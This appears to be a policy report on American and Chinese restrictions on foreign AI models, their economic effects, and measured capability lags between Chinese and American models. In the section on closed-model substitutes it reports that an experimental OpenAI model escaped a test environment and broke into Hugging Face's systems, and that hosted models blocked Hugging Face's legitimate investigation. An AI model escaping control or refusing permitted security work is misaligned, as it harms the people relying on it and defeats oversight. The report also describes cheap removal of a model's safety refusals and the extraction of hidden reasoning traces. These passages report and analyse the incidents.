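Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told CNBC that an outright ban could also conflict with the First Amendment's protection of speech, because the models are freely available online. Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens* reports that Chan and Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, considered procurement rules and published security findings more workable than a ban.

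### What China restricts

China regulates foreign AI services more strictly than the United States does. Rules in force since August 2023 require providers of generative AI to the Chinese public to meet content requirements and, in many cases, pass a security assessment. Regulators can have noncompliant foreign services blocked. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China anyway. The rules exempt companies and research institutes that use a model without offering it to the public, so a Chinese laboratory can download and study an American open-weight model.

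Beijing has also reportedly considered limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. The House Homeland Security and China committees cite these reports as a reason not to depend on Chinese models. Such a limit would be much easier to enforce than an American ban, because Beijing would only have to stop a few developers in China from publishing new weights or selling API access abroad. Beijing could not recall weights already published.

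Chinese developers can also impose conditions. The committees note that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A licence can also cover derivative models, but the developer has to find them before it can enforce the terms.

### How a model loses its origin

Derivatives of foreign models are hard to regulate. One example is Composer 2, which Anysphere built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A programmer using it in Cursor sees only the name Composer 2. The model doesn't need to contact Moonshot, so blocking Moonshot's network addresses won't stop it. Customers can't compare its weights with Kimi's because Anysphere keeps them private. Asking the model who made it is also unreliable, since training can change the answer.

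If another company trained its own model on Composer 2's answers, that model would contain none of Kimi's parameters. Only the company's training records would show the connection to Kimi. The software that programmers write with Cursor contains no model at all.

A bill of materials would help if each company in the chain declared its sources honestly. Otherwise, a regulator needs access to the weights or the training records. Even then, someone has to decide how much influence from a foreign model counts. Section 1651's phrase "substantially derived" would almost certainly cover Composer 2. It might also cover Thinking Machines' Inkling, because its training included text from Kimi. That would exclude an American company's own model from the Pentagon.

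The table shows what each measure covers on paper, whether or not anyone could detect a violation.

| Measure and status | App | Hosted API | Downloaded weights | Fine-tuned derivative | Product built on a derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| App-store removal (South Korea, 2025) | New downloads only | No | No | No | No |
| Network blocks at agencies (in force) | Yes | Yes, at blocked addresses | No | No | No |
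| DHS order on DeepSeek (in force) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in outside products | Yes |
| Section 1532 on DeepSeek, Pentagon (in force) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| Entity List (in force for Zhipu) | No | No | No | No | No |
| Section 1651, Pentagon (proposed) | Yes | Yes | Yes | If "substantially derived" | Probably |
| China FIREWALL Act, federal agencies (proposed) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes |
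| Hawley's import ban (proposed) | Probably | Probably | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| Supply-chain rules (drafted, according to Axios) | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | Depends on the wording | Depends on the wording |
| Liability for American hosts (option, according to Axios) | No | If hosted in the US | Only on rented servers | Only on rented servers | Only if a US host runs the model |
| China's rules on public AI services (in force) | Yes | If offered to the public | If offered to the public | If offered to the public | If offered to the public |
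| Chinese limits on foreign access (reported) | Possibly | Yes | Future releases only | No, if it already exists | No, if it already exists |

The mandatory bans now in force in the United States name DeepSeek and High Flyer but not Moonshot, so none of them covers Composer 2, which is derived from Moonshot's Kimi. A civilian agency may therefore have to remove a small tool built on DeepSeek's R1 while its programmers keep using Composer 2.

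### Why governments want these bans

Most of the reasons in the DHS order concern data. DeepSeek collects personal information, stores it in China and may have to hand it to the Chinese government. CyberScoop notes that some of these privacy concerns also apply to American models. The concerns don't apply when an agency runs a model's weights on its own computers, because the prompts stay there. Airbnb told CNBC that it uses Chinese models only through approved US-based providers.

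The order also warns that the models could contain malware or other vulnerabilities, a concern that could extend to weights. But DHS's example is a set of flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app, which reveal little about the model itself. The House committees argue that a Chinese model may behave differently in ways ordinary evaluations miss. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, calls this argument "handwavy" because any AI system could have hidden problems. Uren also points to DoorDash, which told the committees that it treats the models' outputs as untrusted and checks the files before using them. Yeni Şafak adds that the report did not establish that any of the three companies' use of Chinese models had led to a cyberattack or a leak of sensitive data.

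Bans on use also do nothing about people who misuse a model. The committees cite public reports that an attacker used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model to break into South Korean banks in September and October. Banning DeepSeek from American agencies would not stop such an attacker from using the model.

The committees' fear of dependence draws on the experience with Huawei, whose cheap equipment spread through American telephone networks. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace equipment from Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese company. The comparison partly fits, because replacing a model deep inside a company's software can take months. But a company that has downloaded Qwen can keep running it even if Alibaba raises its prices or stops publishing models, so it depends on Alibaba mainly for the next version.

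Censorship is a better reason to worry about weights, because a model's political bias remains when someone downloads it. Further training may reduce that bias. The State Department told CNBC that Chinese models censor dissent and promote Beijing's views. China's embassy in London called the claim baseless.

The House China committee had already accused DeepSeek in April 2025 of sending Americans' data to China, spreading propaganda and probably stealing from American models, according to PYMNTS's *House Select Committee Says DeepSeek Is Threat to US Security*. The accusation of theft makes a ban look like a response to unfair competition. The Decoder observes that a ban would also protect American providers from cheaper rivals.

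Few of these measures are presented as ways to slow AI development in China. Hawley's bill comes closest, because it would also stop exports of American technology and joint research. John Moolenaar, who chairs the Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the new chip rule on overseas data centres would "help protect America's lead in the AI race". Chan told VOA that safeguards against distillation could slow some Chinese laboratories' interim releases and that limits on computing power would affect the large training runs behind their flagship models. Chip rules and distillation safeguards restrict what developers can obtain, whereas a ban on use restricts their customers.

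### Discouraging use without a ban

Official warnings can change what companies do without banning anything. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, predicted that the government would rely on such warnings, according to The Decoder. "You just create enough regulatory risk that every regulated enterprise backs off," he wrote. He added that the government probably wouldn't want to scare the big cloud providers away from hosting Chinese models, because start-ups would then turn to less trustworthy hosts.

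For example, a hypothetical bank might save $400,000 a year by using Qwen instead of an American model, but have to spend $10 million to replace it quickly if the government banned it. If the bank puts the chance of a ban at 2 per cent a year, the expected cost is $200,000 a year and Qwen is worth using. If an official warning raises that estimate to 5 per cent, the expected cost rises to $500,000, which is more than the saving, so the bank gives up Qwen even though nobody has banned it. A start-up that could replace the model for $50,000 would keep using it.

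Rules for government work can also affect which model federal contractors use for their other customers. A supplier that sells the same software to the Pentagon and to supermarkets may not want to maintain two versions. Zhou expects some contractors and companies in regulated industries to use Chinese models less for such reasons.

Publicity adds to the pressure on companies. When the House committees announced their investigation, Moolenaar said that Airbnb's and Anysphere's use of Chinese models threatened critical infrastructure, according to Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks*. Anysphere has since told the committees that it will explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint. This looks like a response to political pressure, but SpaceX, which bought Anysphere in August, also has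 a commercial reason to replace Kimi because it develops its own Grok models.

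## What does a ban on foreign models do to the spread of capabilities?

Anysphere could give up Kimi fairly easily because its new owner develops its own models. Most American companies that use Chinese models have no comparable alternative. A ban's effect on them would depend on how much they use these models and what they could replace them with. Its effect on a developer such as Moonshot would depend on how much Moonshot gains from American users.

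### How much American companies use Chinese models

The House committees' inquiry provides the most detailed evidence on individual companies. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on American servers. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families, counting only those that cost it at least $5,000 to run. Both companies said they had paid the Chinese developers nothing.

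The committees approached these companies because of their use of Chinese models, so the cases show how much a company can come to rely on one, but not how common such reliance is. Estimating that requires aggregate figures, which are less reliable than they appear.

The most quoted figure for Chinese models' share of use comes from OpenRouter. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* gives the share in its title. Uren gives the same 60 per cent for August 2026, but for all open-weight models, "most of them Chinese", which would make the Chinese share lower. OpenRouter's records leave out companies that run a downloaded model on their own machines, which understates the popularity of Chinese models, and companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, which overstates it. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

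A share of text is also very different from a share of spending. The House committees found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. If every American model on OpenRouter cost 30 times as much as every Chinese one, the Chinese models' 60 per cent of the text would account for less than 5 per cent of the spending. If the American models cost ten times as much, it would account for 13 per cent.

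Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads over a year on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, according to Just Security. ThePrint cites counts by the ATOM Project, an American group that supports open-source AI. In early 2024, Meta's Llama had 10.6 million downloads and Alibaba's Qwen about half a million, but Qwen has since overtaken Llama, by 385.3 million to 346.2 million. These counts are worldwide and cover only open models. A download for a student's experiment counts the same as one for Airbnb's support system, and software that fetches the same model every night adds to the total each time.

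On 22 July 2026 the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies sent the government a letter opposing a ban. According to a commentary for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, the letter cited a survey of founders in Y Combinator's network, nearly half of whom used open-weight models in their products. That figure covers open-weight models from any country, though people often read it as referring only to Chinese ones. Start-ups in one investor's network also aren't typical of American companies.

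Together, the figures make it fairly certain that Chinese models are common among American start-ups and software companies, but they don't support any particular percentage for the whole economy.

### What users would switch to

A ban would cost most companies less than the thirtyfold price difference suggests. That figure compares the most expensive American models with cheap Chinese ones, and it applies only to companies that pay per token. A company with its own chips pays for the chips and the electricity, which cost the same whoever trained the model. If it moved from Qwen to an American open-weight model of the same size, it would lose quality. The Wire China's *Cheap and Open Source Chinese AI Models Are Taking Off* (2025) reports that Univa, a South Korean company that builds software for processing government documents, said Qwen had helped it cut costs by 30 per cent, which is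 a large saving but far smaller than a thirtyfold price cut would bring.

Meta, Nvidia and Thinking Machines publish American open-weight models, but Uren judges them "just not as good as the Chinese ones". In the most recent independent ranking that the House committees reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

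The alternative to a banned foreign model is a closed American one, which will often be better but more expensive. For example, a retailer might use a Chinese model to sort incoming emails and handle refund requests, at a tenth of a cent per message. Sorting an email saves half a cent of staff time, and handling a refund request saves two dollars. If the government bans the Chinese model, and the closest American one costs one cent per message, the retailer will switch models for refunds, where the higher price is small next to the savings. It will stop sorting emails automatically, because that would cost more than it saves. The ban thus reduces adoption mainly in high-volume work that saves little per message, while the most valuable uses continue on American models.

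Sometimes a closed model can't replace an open-weight one, whatever the price. In July 2026, an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to the Atlantic Council commentary, which relies on preliminary accounts, Hugging Face tried to investigate with hosted models, but they blocked the work. The company then ran a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines. An American open-weight model could have done the same work if it had been good enough.

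Access to closed models can also depend on the government. In August 2026, a group of senators told the administration in a letter that its "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" was strengthening the incentive to adopt Chinese open-weight models (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). A company that has just lost access to an American model has good reason to want a model it can keep using.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

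No country appears to have banned private companies from running downloaded foreign models, so there is no direct test of such a ban. The closest thing to an experiment was in Italy, where the data protection authority suddenly blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns on 1 April 2023. The ban lasted until late April.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied what happened to programmers' work. They collected the public activity of over 36,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. They compared Monday to Thursday in the week before the ban with Monday to Thursday in the week after it. Their method, called difference-in-differences, estimates the effect as

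(Italy after − Italy before) − (other countries after − other countries before)

The second bracket removes changes that affected all four countries, such as the approach of Easter. The calculation is valid only if, without the ban, Italian programmers would have followed the same trend as programmers in the other countries. Kreitmeir and Raschky tested this by repeating the calculation with two false dates for the ban, one a week earlier and one in the same season of the previous year, and found hardly any effect on either date.

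The table shows the share of programmers who did any productive work on GitHub on a given day, and the share who closed an "issue" (a reported bug or request). Experienced users are those who opened their accounts before 2017.

| Group | Productive on an average day | Effect of the ban, in points | Closed an issue on an average day | Effect of the ban, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 23.1% | +0.6 | 1.4% | −0.45 |
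| Less experienced | 23.4% | +1.9 | 0.9% | −0.17 |
| Experienced | 22.9% | −0.8 | 2.0% | −0.77 |

Across all users, the effect on output is well within what chance could produce. Closed issues fell by about a third from their normal rate, a statistically significant drop. Less experienced programmers seem to have done slightly more without ChatGPT, and project owners accepted a larger share of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that these programmers had been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes, but can't rule out that it simply distracted them.

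Many people know the study for a very different result, which appeared in its first version. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50 per cent in the first two business days of the ban. That figure covers only releases, or finished versions of a program, by users who listed an employer or other organisation. Their chance of publishing a release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, from an average of 2.4 per cent. Broader measures of output showed no significant change, and the effect on releases disappeared within days. The 2024 paper replaces this version, so the 50 per cent figure is not a reliable estimate of the effect of banning an AI model.

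Many Italians looked for ways around the ban. Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country, jumped in the days after it began. Use of Tor, a network that hides users' addresses, also jumped. *Beyond Code* (2025), another study of the ban, also found that VPN searches rose, then fell back once ChatGPT returned. Searches don't prove that people used VPNs, and Kreitmeir and Raschky had no daily data on VPN use. They also note that many employers forbid such tools on work devices.

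Only part of this evidence applies to a ban on Chinese models. It suggests that individuals will get around a ban quickly and that banning one product does little when others remain available. GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant that used OpenAI's technology, kept working in Italy throughout the ban. The effects on productivity are a poor guide because the study covers only four working days and the ChatGPT of 2023 made far more programming mistakes than current models. An Italian who lost access to ChatGPT also had much less to rebuild than a company that uses a Chinese model in its customer service. The study measured only users, so it contains no evidence that the ban slowed OpenAI.

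### What the Chinese developer loses

A ban could hurt a foreign developer by reducing its revenue, user feedback, or reputation. An open-weight developer has less revenue to lose than one would expect from its popularity.

Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* explains that users can run a downloaded model without the developer's app or API. Alibaba therefore earns nothing from Airbnb's 80,000 exchanges a day. If a company rents Kimi from an American cloud provider, the provider normally keeps the payment unless Kimi's licence entitles its developer, Moonshot, to a share. Developers earn money from open models indirectly, by selling access to their own hosted versions, cloud services or apps.

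Suppose, with invented figures, that a Chinese developer earns $200 million a year, of which $120 million comes from abroad, including $30 million from Americans who use its API. American companies that downloaded the model save another $300 million by using it. An American ban would cost the developer $30 million, or 15 per cent of its revenue, and cost those companies up to $300 million. The developer's share of revenue from abroad, 60 per cent, would overstate its loss because most of that revenue comes from countries the ban doesn't cover. The foreign sales that developers such as MiniMax and Zhipu report in their accounts can mislead in the same way, and can also include consumer apps unrelated to open weights.

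Lost revenue slows a developer only if the developer then spends less on research and computing power. The House Homeland Security and China committees write that leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses, and that state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing power help cover them. If so, a $30 million shortfall may only add slightly to those losses. An independent developer without such backing would be affected more.

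The loss could grow. The committees also conclude that Chinese developers have begun to charge for what they used to give away, for instance through new licence terms for large users. A ban now would stop American companies from becoming paying customers later. This is a better argument for a ban than current revenue, but it also assumes that these companies would pay instead of staying on an older version with a permissive licence.

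The feedback a developer gets from users also depends on how they run the model. A developer can study the requests that reach its own servers and learn where its model fails, but Alibaba can't see the requests that Airbnb sends to its own copies of Qwen. Alibaba still benefits from what users publish, such as bug reports, faster software for running the model and fine-tuned versions. According to Just Security, there are now more than 200,000 derivatives of Qwen. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) presents China's open AI strategy as a way of reinforcing its industrial dominance, and American contributions support that strategy. A ban would probably end most American contributions, but Alibaba would still receive them from other countries.

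The effect on reputation is harder to assess. In July 2026, DoorDash's chief technology officer publicly called a Moonshot model "better quality" and cheaper, according to Fortune (2026). Such praise must help Moonshot win customers and raise money. After a ban, Moonshot would have fewer American companies to cite, although it could still cite the benchmark scores.

### Customers in other countries

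A ban in the United States leaves Chinese models available in other countries, and much of the growth in their use has been worldwide. According to an AFP report on SpaceDaily, Chinese open models' share of global use rose from 1.2 per cent in late 2024 to nearly 30 per cent in August 2025. These figures come from a developers' platform and have the same weaknesses as other marketplace data, but a rise this large is unlikely to be an artefact. Fortune reports that Siemens, the German industrial company, is among those experimenting with Chinese AI for daily operations.

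Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, wants the government to stop its contractors from using Chinese models. In a July 2026 letter to the commerce secretary, he argues that this would create demand for American alternatives, which foreign customers would eventually prefer (Office of Senator Cotton, 2026). The claim about foreign customers is doubtful. Univa chose Qwen to save money, and an American rule does not make Qwen more expensive in Seoul. Foreign customers would switch only if American models became good and cheap enough to compete without protection.

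Lawfare argues that whose models other countries build on matters more than the security risks, because a lead in supplying them "compounds" over time. It expects no country to win outright, since adopters deliberately avoid relying on a single supplier. If that is right, American firms' open-weight releases will affect which models are used in Jakarta or Nairobi far more than rules on which models American companies may run at home.

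An American ban would also not stop misuse abroad, which costs little. Bot Mutiny reports the House committees' finding that the safeguards on Zhipu's newest model could be removed for an estimated $4,400, which cut its refusal rate for harmful requests from roughly 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent.

### A lawful way to learn from Chinese models

American researchers and developers also learn from Chinese models. According to Sequoia Capital, Thinking Machines did its own pretraining for Inkling, then began supervised fine-tuning with text generated by Kimi. It had few comparable models to choose from, because OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models for this purpose.

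If some of Claude's abilities reached Inkling through Kimi, a broad ban would stop Inkling's American developer from lawfully gaining abilities this way, but it wouldn't stop Kimi's Chinese developer from getting them from Claude. The American developer would fall behind as a result.

It is unclear how far behind a ban would leave American open-weight developers. Sequoia doesn't say how much of Inkling's ability came from Kimi and considers the exact amount beside the point. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models could replace Kimi as a teacher, though less well in areas where Kimi is ahead. American developers could also use the other substitutes available to Chinese developers that lose access to Claude, such as experts and extra reinforcement learning, but an open-weight developer with limited funds would have more trouble paying for these than OpenAI would. The ban would therefore do the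 most harm to the companies its supporters hope will replace Qwen and Kimi.

Sequoia proposes that the leading American companies sell training rights to approved companies in the United States and allied countries. The sellers could offer models somewhat behind their newest, meter and audit access, and withhold sensitive skills in biology and hacking. Sequoia invests in start-ups that would benefit from this. Even so, if Congress wants to cut off access to Chinese models, it makes sense to provide an American alternative first.

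### China without American services

China is a second, much longer case. Kreitmeir and Raschky list it among the countries where ChatGPT is not accessible. Chinese developers have had their home market for chatbots largely to themselves, and they have become the closest followers of the leading American developers. A supporter of bans could cite this as proof that protecting a market builds strong domestic developers.

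We can't conclude that excluding American models caused Chinese developers to succeed, because other factors could explain their success. The state supported them, they employed many talented researchers, and American export rules gave them a strong reason to use chips efficiently. Russia and North Korea also lack ChatGPT but have produced nothing like Qwen, which suggests that exclusion alone isn't enough. Chinese rules also account for only part of the exclusion, since OpenAI and Anthropic chose not to serve China. The exclusion was also incomplete, since Chinese customers could download Llama and reach Claude through resellers. Finally, there was no earlier period of open competition to compare it with.

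Studies of Chinese internet censorship summarised in Kreitmeir and Raschky's 2023 paper also suggest that bans work unevenly. When China suddenly blocked Instagram, many users turned to circumvention tools. But in a field experiment, giving Chinese internet users free access to uncensored sites did not by itself increase their demand for uncensored information. Because most people settle for what is easily available, a ban can affect adoption a good deal even if determined users can evade it.

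The Chinese case is more informative about the excluded foreign developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have had no lawful sales in one of the world's largest markets, but they had plenty of customers and investors elsewhere and still build the leading models. Alibaba and Moonshot can sell in China and most of the rest of the world, so losing American users would probably not stop them either, although the lost revenue might hurt a poorer company more than it hurt OpenAI.

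### A second Huawei, or a tax on users

The chairmen of the two House committees base their case for restrictions on earlier experience with Chinese hardware. A congressional committee warned against Huawei's and ZTE's equipment in 2012, years before Congress paid for its removal, but carriers, mostly small and rural, kept buying it because it was affordable and worked. The chairmen say something similar happened with DJI's drones, which police departments, farmers and power companies widely adopted before the government restricted new foreign drone models in December 2025. They write that waiting made the problem more expensive in both cases.

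DoorDash's evidence to the committees only partly supports this. The company said that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately, which isn't possible with a rural telephone network.

Chinese models are harder to find than Huawei's equipment was. The public learned that Composer 2 was based on Kimi only because an independent developer recognised it. OODA Loop's *China’s AI for All Offensive Defies US Containment Playbook* argues that a government can put tariffs on cars and ban 5G equipment, but has much less control over software that people can download, modify and run themselves. The Huawei case is a good reason to find out where Chinese models are running, but a weaker reason to ban them everywhere.

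Supporters of restrictions also want to protect American developers. The Center for a New American Security argues, in an article summarised by CNAS (2026), that the spread of Chinese models among American companies is "displacing America's own open-source AI developers". This is plausible, since it is hard to attract users to a model when better ones are free. But a ban wouldn't necessarily bring these developers revenue. American companies earn as little directly from open weights as Alibaba does, and many customers who lost Qwen would go to OpenAI or Anthropic. Public computing power or government contracts would help American open-weight developers more reliably, and the committees recommend both.

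Opponents say that a ban would mostly hurt the country that imposed it. Y Combinator's letter called it "a tax on intelligence" that would burden American start-ups while their foreign competitors kept access to every model. According to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026), Microsoft organised a separate letter defending open-weight models in general, which 235 companies eventually signed, with OpenAI among the later signatories. Anthropic didn't sign but said it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. Many of these companies have money at stake, since start-ups want cheap models and Nvidia sells the chips that run them. The Atlantic Council commentary is also by a partner in a venture capital firm that invests in AI.

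A company's choice of model can also harm people outside the company. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, says in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) that companies and utilities will "ignore security and safety issues" to save money. If a power company's model contains a hidden flaw, its customers suffer too, and Sequoia notes that having the weights doesn't let anyone prove the model has no such flaw. This is a serious reason to restrict Chinese models in power grids or military systems. A restaurant-booking app poses far less danger to others, and banning Qwen there would raise the app's costs without taking any chips or training data away from Alibaba.

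## Has the gap to the frontier changed as restrictions tightened?

If limits on outputs hold followers back, the capability lag should have grown since American providers began tightening those limits in 2024, unless something else shrank it at the same time. In early 2026, open-weight models were slightly further behind the frontier on general ability than in earlier years, but closer to it on cyber tasks.

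### How Epoch AI turns scores into months

Epoch AI computes the lag between Chinese and American models from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For each day, it takes the best Chinese score so far and finds the last day when the best American score was no higher. The lag is the time between those two days, and the headline figure is the average lag over all days. Epoch AI treats scores within one point of each other as equal.

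For example, the best Chinese model in mid-December 2025 was Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which scored 145.3. OpenAI's o3, released on 16 April 2025, scored 146.8, more than a point higher. The last day American models were level with Qwen3-Max was therefore 15 April, so the lag on 15 December was eight months. If Qwen3-Max had scored half a point more, it would have counted as equal to o3. The matching date would then have moved to July, when xAI released the stronger Grok 4, and the lag would have been just over five months.

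Half a point is much less than the uncertainty in these scores. Epoch AI's range for Qwen3-Max runs from 139.8 to 153.2. The lag on any single day can therefore be wrong by months, so the average is more reliable.

From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models were on average seven months behind the frontier, with a range of four to 14 months. The gap was widest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, 14 months after GPT-4's release.

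### Why the open-weight lag looks shorter

In a separate series, Epoch AI compares open-weight models with closed ones. Open-weight models lagged by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, and four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. The seven-month figure comes from a series that measures something different, so comparing it with the four-month figure does not show that Chinese developers nearly halved their lag.

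The open-weight series includes American and French models, which were sometimes ahead of the Chinese ones. In the summer of 2023, Meta's Llama 2 scored 113, while the Chinese Baichuan1-7B scored about 90.

The rule for catching up probably matters more. In the open-weight series, a follower counts as having caught up unless the leader is significantly better. Epoch AI tests this by recalculating the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and the follower passes if it comes out ahead in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations. If the follower needed a higher score outright, the lag for 2026 would be six months. Epoch AI's table shows about the same lag at the end of May 2026. The best open-weight model with a score at that point was Kimi K2.6, at 151.6. The first closed model to beat that score was Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released just over six months earlier,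 on 18 November 2025.

Epoch AI compares the three-month and four-month figures and calls the newer gap slightly larger. This is the best evidence that the general gap grew as restrictions tightened, but the increase is one month, and the choice of rule alone changes the measured gap by two months.

### Cyber tests, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open-weight models 4–7 months behind the frontier, down from 6–10 months for models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. In a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours,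 GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse than the headline range suggests. In the simulated attack, it fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier even at release.

AISI measures the gap as the time between the two models' release dates. Epoch AI also counts the time after the follower's release, until a better model replaces the follower's. Under Epoch AI's method, a model that is four months behind at release is seven months behind three months later if nothing better has appeared, so AISI's figures would be higher if measured this way.

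The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) obtained similar results for GLM-5.2 on 8 July. Overall, the model performed about as well as GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of about six months. In cybersecurity, it performed about as well as Opus 4.6, a lag of about four months.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 a week later, on 16 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it above GLM-5.2 but well below the newest American models. In the simulated attack, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. On ExploitBench, which uses 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best American models did so for about 20.

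In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) estimated K3's general lag from early benchmark results. K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI, but only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combined score. Tasks for software agents and short programming problems, both strengths of K3, make up 58 per cent of that index. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. The choice of index changes the estimated lag by more than three months, about as much as a follower might lose through a successful block on distillation.

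Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August. KrASIA reports that it ranked second to Claude Fable 5 on FrontierSWE, an outside test of difficult software projects. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 was about as good at building cyber exploits as Claude Mythos Preview, which was four months older.

| Measure | Models compared | Lag in months | When the count stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, Epoch AI | Chinese and American, 2023 to 2025 | 7 (range 4 to 14) | Every day, then averaged |
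| ECI, Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 | Every day, then averaged |
| ECI, Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed, January to May 2026 | 4 (6 under the stricter rule) | Every day, then averaged |
| Cyber tasks, AISI | Open-weight models of January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 | Follower's release |
| Cyber tasks, AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4 to 7 | Follower's release |
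| Overall ability, CAISI | GLM-5.2 | About 6 | Follower's release |
| ECI, estimated by scaling01 | Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 | Follower's release |
| Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 | Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 | Follower's release |
| Exploit building, Anthropic | GLM-5.3 | About 4 | Follower's announcement |

### The restrictions in order

The next table lists the main restrictions on outputs alongside the measurements of the gap closest to them in date. It leaves out the bans on foreign models because they restrict users and would affect a developer's progress only indirectly. The figures in points are the think tank SCSP's readings of the ECI.

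| Date | Restriction | Nearest reading |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | OpenAI starts blocking API traffic from China | 14 months in May 2024 |
| September 2024 | OpenAI hides o1's reasoning traces | 3 points in January 2025 |
| During 2025 | Google hides Gemini's traces, and Anthropic starts summarising long ones | 9 points in November 2025 |
| September 2025 | Anthropic extends its regional ban to companies with Chinese majority owners | 9 points in November 2025 |
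| April 2026 | Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview from general release | 4 months, open-weight, January to May 2026 |
| August to October 2026 | Anthropic closes several ways of extracting hidden traces | GLM-5.3, announced before most of these changes |

The gap in points had almost closed by January 2025 but widened again by November, so whether restrictions appear to have worked depends on the period chosen. The individual episodes are more informative than the overall sequence.

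### From o1 to R1 in 130 days

OpenAI released a preview of o1, with its reasoning hidden, on 12 September 2024. Epoch AI dates the preview of QwQ-32B, Alibaba's reasoning model, to 28 November and DeepSeek's R1 to 20 January 2025. R1 followed o1 by 130 days, and no lag in Epoch AI's series for Chinese models is shorter.

This is strong evidence that a capable follower can build a reasoning model without the leader's traces. DeepSeek might have extracted some traces, but even the US agencies that accuse it of copying twelve American models do not list o1 among them. DeepSeek also showed with R1-Zero that reinforcement learning alone could produce much of the reasoning ability.

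The dates also limit how long hiding the traces can have delayed DeepSeek. Even if OpenAI had shown them in full, DeepSeek could not have collected any before 12 September. If collecting the traces, training on them and testing the result would have taken six weeks, hiding them delayed DeepSeek's first reasoning model by at most three months, and perhaps not at all.

That limit applies only to one model. Hidden traces may have hindered DeepSeek more later, when it needed help with harder problems. R1 also did not fully catch up. Although OpenAI hid o1's traces, it announced that the model had learned to reason through reinforcement learning and did better when it thought for longer. Knowing that this worked may have helped researchers at a lab trying to catch up more than any number of traces would have.

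DeepSeek's speed is also a poor guide to how hiding o1's traces affected other developers. People discuss DeepSeek because it was fast, but a developer that needed the traces and gave up without them would have published nothing.

### Closing regional access

If OpenAI's July 2024 block and Anthropic's wider September 2025 ban had cut off all access, they would have been a better test of whether restrictions affect the gap than hidden traces are, but they cut off much less. Anthropic attributed about 190 million exchanges to Chinese developers in 2026, after both measures were in force.

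The episode therefore shows that announcing a regional restriction does not stop determined developers from getting access through resellers. Because these developers never lost access, we can't tell how they would have fared without it.

The restrictions may have affected smaller Chinese companies and universities, which are less able to run thousands of accounts. The lag series would not show this, because it follows only the best Chinese model on each day.

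### Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave access only to selected organisations. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's skill at turning software flaws into working attacks as a "step-change" over earlier models and a main reason for the limited release.

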